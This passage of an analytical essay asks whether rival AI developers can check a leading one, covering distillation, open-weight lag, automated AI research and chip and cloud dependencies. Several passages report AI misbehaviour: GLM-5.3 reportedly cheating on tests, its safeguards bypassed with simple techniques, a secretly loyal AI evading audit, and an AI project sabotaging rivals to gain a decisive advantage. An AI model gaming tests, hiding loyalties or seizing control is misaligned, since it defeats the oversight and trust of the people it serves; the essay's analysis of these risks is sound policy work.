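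A crash would hurt some AI developers more than others. Google, Meta and Amazon can pay for AI out of profits from other businesses, which the AI Now Institute argues lets them absorb losses now and gain later. OpenAI depends on outside money. If investors refused to provide more, it would have to cut its spending on new models or find a buyer, and few companies apart from the technology giants could afford to buy it. Anthropic loses less money, but a long enough crash could put it in the same position, and two of the giants already own part of it.

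If Google bought Anthropic, the HHI for API spending would rise by 990 points to about 5,070, and the effective number would fall to about two. Regulators would presume that the merger was harmful. But the US guidelines make an exception for a failing company that cannot reorganize and has no other buyer that would harm competition less, and these conditions are much easier to show during a crash. That is a good reason to take seriously Wheeler's point about acting early.

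The railroad comparison is limited because a failed developer's models would soon be obsolete, whereas the track was still there when Morgan arrived. A buyer would mainly get researchers, customers and contracts for computing power, and the researchers could leave. The gap between investment and income has also narrowed since March 2026, when *After the AI Crash* described companies investing trillions of dollars on the basis of tens of billions in revenue. By the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported $27 billion in revenue in a single quarter, though this is still small compared with the trillions being invested.

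A crash could even bring in new developers, depending on who gets the hardware. *After the AI Crash* proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centers into a public cloud. Groups that can't afford to build a data center might then be able to train large models on it.

### Four possible markets

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) thinks the structure of the market is still unsettled. He builds four scenarios from two uncertainties: how interchangeable models will become, and how much capital it will take to build a competitive one.

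In the "Generic AI" scenario, models are cheap and interchangeable, like medicines after their patents expire, and more companies catch up with the frontier. In "Brent Crude AI", models are also interchangeable, but only a few very rich companies can afford to produce them. In "Specialized Frontiers", developers need little capital, there are many separate frontiers, and companies hold lasting leads in fields where they have data that others lack. In "Big AI", each generation of models needs more capital than the last, models remain distinct, and a few giants share the profits.

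The number of developers would be a misleading guide to how strong the check is in at least two of these markets. Brent Crude AI has few developers, but a customer who distrusted one could easily move to another. Specialized Frontiers has many, but if one leads in hacking while others lead in medicine and law, the leader in hacking may have no rival able to stop it. In Generic AI, the many developers would still depend on a few suppliers of chips and computing power, which Gahntz expects to do well in every scenario.

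In today's market, cheap open-weight models are doing a growing share of the work, as in the Generic AI scenario, while most of the money goes to three developers that charge high prices, as in the Big AI scenario. At the frontier, where a check on power matters most, Big AI seems to be the closer description.

Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify frontier laboratories' valuations. If the market moved toward one of the other three scenarios, investors could lose confidence in OpenAI and Anthropic and cause the kind of bust that Wheeler fears. Cheaper models might therefore drive some independent developers out of the field before they brought in new ones.

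## How fast can followers catch up with a leader?

A developer that falls behind may still be able to check the leader if it catches up soon enough. It can avoid repeating some of the leader's work by training on the outputs of the leader's models, hiring the leader's staff, reading its papers, or starting from a model published for download. The faster these shortcuts work, the shorter the lead, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability.

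### Training on the leader's answers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, to make a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large one. A follower can also do it with a competitor's model, usually against the competitor's terms of use.

Suppose a follower wants its model to write better programs. It sends 200,000 programming problems to the leader's model, five times each, and gets a million answers. It tests every answer and discards the failures, which might leave 600,000. Then it trains its own model to predict those answers one token at a time, adjusting the model's parameters to raise the probability of each next token. With enough examples, the model also gets better at problems that weren't in the set.

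A leading model's answers are cheap to buy. Prices in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) imply that a million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20 in October. At that price, five billion tokens would cost about $100,000, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic spends on developing models.

Distillation works best for skills that are visible in an answer and easy to check, such as programming, mathematics, writing style and software tool use. It works less well when the leader hides the model's reasoning. It also misses whatever the follower doesn't think to ask about, and it doesn't reveal how the leader will build its next model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that foreign copies did not match the full capabilities of American models. He added that copying let foreign developers strip out security protections, according to the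 Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

Kratsios accused mostly Chinese groups of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes such campaigns as sending millions of queries to a model, but Lawfare mentions one against Google's Gemini that used only 100,000.

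NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies describe a gray market of "transfer stations", which pass requests to American models from places where the developers don't offer them. They say the companies also shared bulk-bought subscriptions among their staff, switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one, and checked whether the answers had been tampered with. They allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

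The agencies say in the advisory that DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek was still releasing new versions of its V3 model that December, so it may have distilled these two models later than the agencies say.

Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese documents. The American agencies agree that the technique is legitimate and useful. They object to the scale, the disguised accounts and the broken terms of use, and the Chinese reply does not really address those objections.

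People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' development strategy, and an unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gives some support to the second view. Five months after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks without human help. Z.ai could learn from models on public sale, and the agencies say it took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. But it would have had trouble querying Mythos Preview, so it probably did a good deal of the work itself.

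### Hiring people who know what works

Suppose a researcher at the leading developer spends a year testing 20 ways to train a model, and 19 of them fail. If she moves to a rival, trade-secret law forbids her to take code or documents with her, but she still knows which 19 experiments to skip. Companies rarely publish their failures, so hiring is one of the few ways a rival can learn about them. She cannot bring the leader's computers or data, or her former colleagues, and her knowledge goes out of date as the leader makes further progress.

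California makes it easy for researchers to move between rival developers. The state has refused to enforce almost all non-compete agreements since 1872, so an engineer can usually leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic right away. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban these agreements nationwide in 2024, but a court blocked the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. British law gives employees less freedom to move. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some of its staff in Britain. If rivals are only months apart, much of what a researcher knows will be out of date by the end of a year-long non-compete.

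However, people don't always move from the leader to the followers. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. This helped Anthropic while it was catching up. Now that it leads in sales to businesses, the same flow would increase its lead.

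### Papers and downloadable models

A published paper lets a follower rebuild a method without discovering it. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Papers spread ideas to everyone at once but often leave out the data, the failed attempts and much of the engineering.

Secrecy about a method may not last long. OpenAI gave only a general account of how it had trained its reasoning model o1 when it released the model in September 2024. About four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published a much fuller description of its training. Other developers could then learn from DeepSeek what OpenAI had withheld. The American agencies say that DeepSeek used distilled data for R1, so it may not have worked out the method entirely on its own.

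A follower can get all the abilities of an open-weight model at once, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. It can run the model on its own or rented chips and train it further, and the original developer can't switch it off. This makes such models attractive to anyone defending against the leader. The download usually doesn't include the training data or the full training method, so a group that can run the model may still be unable to build a better one.

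### Between two and ten months behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. He uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day when a closed model with at least the same score was publicly available, and counts the days since then.

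On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. These gaps grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Earlier open-weight models had similar gaps at launch, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 to 130 for DeepSeek's R1.

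Open-weight models trail closed models by more in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, finds that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Ho's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* says that Epoch's measure of hacking ability combines about fifteen tests. Epoch reported in May that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its index of general ability.

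*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that two open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 tests of various abilities. It estimates a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

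| What the tests measured | Source | Open-weight models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months (best American model: 6) |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Various abilities, public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
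| Various abilities, private questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

How far followers lag depends partly on the subject. Some hacking attacks require a model to find a flaw, write a program to exploit it and keep going when something fails. AISI found a lag of about four months on narrow hacking tasks but seven on longer ones, which suggests that followers copy separate skills sooner than they learn to combine them. Leading developers also restrict hacking more than most other abilities, so followers have fewer good answers from leading models to train on.

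How close a follower appears also depends on the index. Raschka's puts Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1. Willison reports that on a different Artificial Analysis index, Kimi scored 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at 53.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch gave an earlier Kimi model, K2.6, a score of 151.6 in April, with a plausible range from 148 to 159. The bottom of that range is just below the score of GPT-5, which was more than eight months old at the time, and the top is slightly above that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. Averages over many models are more reliable, but a difference of one or two months between studies' estimates of the lag may mean very little.

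### Why the real lead may be longer

Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on questions like those in public tests, so the models do better on the tests than in ordinary work. If followers do this more than leaders, public scores make them look closer to the leaders than they are. That would explain why the gap on private questions in the LessWrong post is almost twice as large. But running followers' models through outside hosting companies may have lowered some scores and exaggerated the difference.

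A model can also cheat during a test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 did so in tests by the security company Irregular. The model still showed real ability in a controlled experiment by Epoch AI, where it built working attacks on six versions of Firefox from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

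All of these lags start when the leader releases a model publicly, and Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and uses it internally until it goes on sale in May, and a follower releases an equal model in August. The published lag is three months, but the follower has only matched what the leader had seven months earlier. The follower may also have private models, so the real lag is closer to the published one if both companies hold their work back for similar periods. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, only 12 days before it published the weights, so on Raschka's index Moonshot itself was only about 52 days behind.

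Raschka's figure also describes the past. It gives the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, but a check on power depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. These times are equal only if the leader and follower improve at the same speed. Kimi has to gain 31 points to match Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. That would take about three months at ten points a month, or about six months at five.

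### What the leader can withhold

A follower that catches up by distillation can copy only what the leader lets people use. If the leader sells last year's model and keeps this year's for itself, distillation will help followers match only last year's. Holding back the newer model would mean losing sales, but that might not deter someone preparing to seize power.

The three agencies want American developers to make their models harder to copy even while selling access to them. They recommend watching for suspicious accounts, sharing information between companies and subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers. A government worried about China has good reasons to want this, but if the measures work, they will also lengthen the lead of whichever American company is in front.

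The leader can also restrict other ways of catching up by no longer publishing its research, paying people more to stay, and telling each team little about what the others are doing. If AI takes over much of the research, fewer people will have knowledge that a rival could gain by hiring them. Having more customers is another advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could dominate one technical area by training continuously on feedback from their users, which a follower with few users cannot do.

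The leader can't control whether a follower publishes its weights, but the follower may have its own reasons to stop. For example, a company that gives away its best models may find it hard to pay for the next one. Meta let anyone download Llama 3.1 in 2024, but its 2026 model Muse Spark is available only through Meta's service, according to Epoch AI's data. Alibaba publishes some of its Qwen models and keeps others closed.

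Chip shortages hold back even a follower that knows everything the leader knows. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Distillation reduces what a follower must spend on research and training, so Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that it could weaken American limits on chip sales. But the follower would still need chips to run millions of copies of the finished model.

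### Enough time for a takeover?

Mythos Preview shows that a leader can gain useful but limited time by withholding a model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that limiting access could no longer keep advanced hacking capabilities out of the wrong hands. That was somewhat early, because CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. But GLM-5.3 had arrived by September. Anthropic's restrictions had lasted about five months, during which its partners found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software.

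Those months helped defenders, but a plotter could have used them too. In the AI Futures Project's story of the secretly loyal AI, a lead of three to six months is enough to defeat the rivals' audit, and open-weight models are now about that far behind. When followers catch up this quickly, it is hard for one company to keep an ability to itself for years and slowly build a position nobody can challenge. But fast followers offer much less protection against someone who can seize control in a few weeks.

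A follower can sometimes be useful without matching the leader. An old model can repair many of the security holes that a new one would exploit, and it can keep a ministry running after the leader cuts off service. But GLM-5.3 is available to attackers too, and Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, using simple techniques. A follower that trains on the leader's answers may also inherit its faults. If somebody had hidden a loyalty in the leader's model, the follower could unknowingly pick up some of it, and would then be a poor choice to guard against the leader.

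OpenAI and Google are better placed than most followers to resist a leading Anthropic, because they do their own frontier research and don't have to wait for Anthropic's releases. If they fell behind too, the world would depend on followers that might need the leader's models to catch up.

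## Could automated AI research put one developer out of reach?

Followers have stayed within months of the leader partly because people did most of the research at every company, and no company's researchers think ten times as fast as another's. If AI did the research instead, the company with the best AI might also improve it fastest.

### A loop that can speed up or fade

AI already helps write the code, run the experiments and produce the training data for the models that will replace it. A better model does this work faster, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the work again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which an AI system could design and develop its successor entirely on its own. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. But even an AI that does only part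 of the research can help the next model arrive sooner.

If AI automates AI research, whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation also takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2) and the third just under 7. If each takes three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. So progress accelerates only if the speed of research grows by a larger factor each generation than the work does.

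In the accelerating case, the waits between generations shrink so fast that infinitely many generations would mathematically fit into four years. In reality, a shortage of chips, energy or new ideas would slow the loop at some point, but nobody knows how far AI would have advanced by then.

### From three months ahead to thirty

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of a follower, and both have been improving at the same speed. The leader then builds an AI that makes its research ten times faster. The follower needs three months to build an equally good AI, and in that time the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 30 months.

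Measured in time, though, the lead has not grown. Once the follower has the same AI, its research also becomes ten times faster, and it can cover those 30 months of progress in three. A follower that repeats the leader's steps three months later stays three months behind, however fast both are moving. But if it can't get the same speed-up, perhaps because it has too few chips, it will need 30 months just to reach the leader's current level.

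A twofold speed-up would give the leader only six months of progress instead of 30.

A shortage of compute could have a similar effect. Suppose half of research time goes on thinking and coding and the other half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes only the thinking and coding ten times faster, work that took 100 days now takes 55, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the overall speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. AI might partly get around the limit by choosing better experiments, so that it needs fewer.

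The follower could also learn from the leader by distilling its models, hiring its staff or buying its products. Suppose the leader sells a model that makes anyone's research five times faster. The follower would then reach the leader's starting point in 18 days instead of three months, and the leader would gain only six months of progress in those 18 days.

| What happens to the leader's research | Leader's progress before the follower reaches its starting point, at the old pace | Lead in time afterwards |
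|---|---|---|
| Ten times faster | 30 months | 3 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 3 months |
| Ten times faster, except for experiments that take half the time | 5.5 months | 3 months |
| Ten times faster, but the follower buys a fivefold speed-up | 6 months | 18 days |

Thirty months of progress is a very large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the length grows about 180-fold in 30 months. If the follower's AI could do tasks that take a person four minutes, the leader's could do tasks that take a person twelve hours.

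A gap like that might be enough for a takeover even if it lasts only three months. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to dominate the world completely. The project might disarm other militaries without bloodshed, or sabotage rival projects before they caught up. Forethought calls this speculative and says it depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it lasts, and how much the project can do without outside help. It also thinks a private company is less likely than a government to succeed, because the company's own government starts with far more force and can step in. The argument for competition doesn't include a friendly government among its four premises, so government intervention is a separate check.

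### How much of the research AI does now

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The figure does not directly measure how much faster research became. Even if that 26% had taken no time and the rest had gone on as before, research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast.

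Other figures from Anthropic are hard to compare. In March the company polled 130 research staff, and their median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by about four, according to gentic.news. But in August Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The staff may have overestimated their gains, or they may have been right about only the tasks that AI helped with. A fourfold speed-up on half of the work makes the whole only 1.6 times as fast. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

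Judgment about what to try next may be the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic tested Claude's judgment by comparing its choices with those of Anthropic's researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, but reports differ on what the score measures. According to gentic.news, it is how often Claude's choice was better than the researcher's, while The Next Web describes it as how often Claude matched the researcher's judgment. The 64% score is stronger evidence that Claude might be ready to direct research if the first description is correct.

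Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and more investment.

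A few weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran without people. He used the term more loosely than Anthropic does, to mean AI that helps researchers build its successors. AI could be a major factor in that sense without making progress faster than before, if it only made up for research getting harder. The four models were also all versions of Gemini 4, so their release does not show four generations of progress.

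If Anthropic's August estimate of a less than twofold speed-up is right, automated AI research has not yet put any developer out of reach. A leader three months ahead would make less than six months' worth of progress before a follower reached the leader's starting point.

But Anthropic expects more from automated AI research, and its business apparently depends on it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing for its stock market debut as making self-improvement the core business plan. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without self-improvement. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, describes an amended filing from November 2, in which Anthropic warned that future models might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. The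 definition comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its plan for handling the risks of more capable models. Anthropic had not classed any current model as meeting it. The company also told investors that it did not expect to be able to let Claude build new frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision.

A company selling shares has a reason to make its technology sound powerful, but it also faces legal trouble if it misleads investors. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a similar forecast in May, before the filing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

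### A lead that outsiders cannot see

Public rankings, like the published lags, leave out unreleased models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put four American developers almost level in March 2026, using a ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that people would prefer Anthropic's model only about 53% of the time. But the ranking did not include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's researchers were already working with that month.

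In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. On June 2 it added about 150 more, and a week later it launched Fable 5. Anthropic's researchers were therefore using a model of this class at least ten weeks before most of the world could. If the model made their research one and a half times as fast, they did 15 weeks of work in those ten. If a future model made research ten times as fast, they would do 100 weeks of work, or nearly two years' worth, in the same time.

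Faster research would also weaken the commercial pressure to release models. A developer has a limited number of chips, and the chips that serve customers can't also run automated research. If automation makes research only a little faster, the income from customers is probably worth more than the extra research. If it makes research ten times faster, a developer with enough money might do better to keep the model and the chips for itself.

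Mythos was a fairly harmless case, because Anthropic announced the model and rivals knew what they had to match. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift (2026)* reports that in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by September, so in that one ability a follower was quicker than Anthropic expected. Someone planning to take control would not announce such a model, and rivals might not know they had fallen behind.

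Even the leading developer may not know how far ahead it is. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic admitted in an amended filing that it had once failed to notice in time that its research had sped up greatly, and that this could happen again. Outsiders have less information and would probably be no better at noticing such a change.

### Making the leader share

In Forethought's 2024 note on whether the West should have a single AGI project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson proposed three ways to stop a leading developer from getting out of reach. Outsiders could oversee how it trains and uses its AI. The leader could be required to offer everyone cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also be required to sell rivals the weights of its somewhat weaker models. They thought such measures, if implemented well, could make a decisive advantage very unlikely,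 though the leader would still be hugely powerful. They called the note rough and did not work out the details, which matter a great deal.

Oversight is the best protection against a hidden lead, provided the overseers see unreleased models and how the company uses them. Anthropic's scaling policy already includes outside review of its risk reports, but the company wrote the policy and can change it. The reviews would also have to be frequent. If research were ten times faster, an inspector who visited every three months could miss as much progress as used to take 30 months.

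Cheap access would help rivals keep up, as in the example where the follower buys a fivefold speed-up. It would also leave the leader with fewer chips for its own research. But rivals would need permission to use the model to build competing ones, which developers' terms usually forbid. Regulators would also have to define "nearly as good", because if research ran at ten times its old speed, a model only a month old would be behind by what used to be ten months of progress. And since the model would still run on the leader's computers, the leader could cut rivals off.

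Requiring the sale of the weights would remove that last risk. Hadshar and Davidson would apply this rule to models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for the leader's best model. Effective compute counts better methods as extra computing power, so a method that gets the same result with a third of the compute triples effective compute.

Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year. A model with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is then about a year behind, and the leader's rivals would rarely want it, because they are already closer than that. If AI made this growth ten times faster, a tenfold gap would open in just over five weeks. The follower in the worked example could then buy a model that trails the leader by 12 months of progress at the old pace, instead of trailing by 30 months. The rule would therefore matter mainly when one developer was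 pulling far ahead, which is a point in its favor.

A leading developer could still get around a requirement to sell models to its rivals. It might train one small model and one enormous one, with nothing in between worth selling, or set a price that no rival could pay. Regulators would struggle to check its effective compute figures, which depend on methods the company keeps secret. Buyers would also need enough chips to run the model and would have to check it for hidden loyalties. Each sale would create another copy that thieves could target, though selling to a few rivals is safer than letting anyone download the weights.

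Both kinds of forced sharing make being first less profitable. That could calm a dangerous race, but it could also discourage investors from funding the developers that are supposed to check the leader. Hadshar and Davidson's limit of ten times less compute is a reasonable compromise, because it lets the leader profit from its newest models.

A government would have to set up the inspections and the rules on sharing before research accelerated. If legislators waited for clear evidence of a tenfold speed-up and then took a year to pass a law, the leader would in that year make progress that would have taken ten years at the old pace.

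## Do the rivals depend on the same chips, factories and clouds?

Rules that make a leading developer share its models can keep rivals close in capability, but a capable rival can't resist much if someone else can switch off its computers. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. Much of that money will go to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all develop their own AI models.

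### From lithography machines to data centers

Making AI chips requires lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Demand for ASML's machines will probably exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, according to Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports that the company had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028. Nobody could replace ASML soon. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

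TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses these machines to make chips that other companies design. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at about 70% in 2025. Its share of the best AI chips is higher, since it makes nearly all of those designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It also does much of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Samsung and Intel can make advanced chips too, but a designer would have to rework its chip for their factories, test it and wait for space on the production line, which could easily take two years. TSMC has opened a plant in Arizona, but most of its advanced production is still in Taiwan, where a Chinese blockade could stop it.

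AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processors busy. Counterpoint Research estimated that in the second quarter of 2025 the Korean company SK Hynix shipped 62% of this memory, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%. Buyers therefore have alternatives, but they can't switch immediately. Samsung needed about a year and a half to get one of its memory products through Nvidia's tests.

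Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that chips designed by Nvidia provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that chips designed by Google and Amazon provided much of the rest. Many developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, so switching to another company's chips can take months of engineering. A developer that already uses several kinds of chip can move work between them much faster.

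Cloud companies put the chips in data centers and rent them out. Amazon received 29% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Synergy Research Group. The big AI contracts are distributed differently. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts signed contracts for AI computing at their maximum value. Oracle and Microsoft each have about $300 billion (19%), and Amazon has $248 billion (16%). A customer could move between clouds in weeks or months if there were spare chips, but a new data center usually takes more than a year to build.

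The suppliers at the top of this chain are the hardest to replace, but losing them would affect a developer slowly. If ASML stopped shipping machines, TSMC would keep using the ones it has, and if TSMC stopped, developers would keep running the chips they already have. Suppose a developer doubles its computing power every year and then gets no new chips for six months. It would still have as much computing power as when the stoppage began, but about 29% less than it had planned. A cloud company, by contrast, can cut off a model within minutes.

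### Who rents from whom

Forlini (2026) describes Anthropic's main suppliers in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and *OpenAI's $122B push for AI infrastructure* lists OpenAI's. The table adds other developers whose arrangements are fairly well known. A dash means the developer relies mainly on its own data centers.

| Developer | Whose chips it uses | Who runs its data centers | Competitors it rents from |
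|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX | All four |
| OpenAI | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Cerebras, its own (with Broadcom) | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave, Google | Google, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Google | Its own (with Broadcom), Nvidia | Google | – |
| xAI | Nvidia | SpaceX, its owner | – |
| Meta | Nvidia, AMD, its own (with Broadcom) | Meta, CoreWeave, Google | Google |
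| Alibaba | Nvidia, its own | Alibaba | – |
| DeepSeek | Nvidia, Huawei | DeepSeek | – |

Google develops frontier models and also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If someone tried to take control through Google, some of the rivals that should stop them would be running on Google's machines.

Anthropic's commitments are the best documented, because it has to describe them to investors. It owes Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by June 2033, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It must pay these sums even if it doesn't use the capacity. Its disclosed commitments total $895.4 billion, excluding an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments for more compute, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96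 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026).

OpenAI has published less. AIStockWire puts OpenAI's signed compute contracts at $730 billion, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The investor Tunguz counts $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035, including $350 billion for Broadcom, $100 billion for Nvidia and $90 billion for AMD. The two counts cover different kinds of deal, so the lower figure doesn't show that OpenAI has cut its plans.

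Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, which owns xAI, deserves the most attention because a large part of Anthropic's computing power will soon come from a company that Elon Musk runs. In May 2026 Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. The companies have since expanded the arrangement, and Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that the bill will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. For comparison, Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion a month on compute and infrastructure from all its suppliers in the third quarter.

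That contract is also one of the easiest to end. The initial periods of the SpaceX agreements end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can leave the Google and Amazon agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. The Microsoft agreement is similar, but Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

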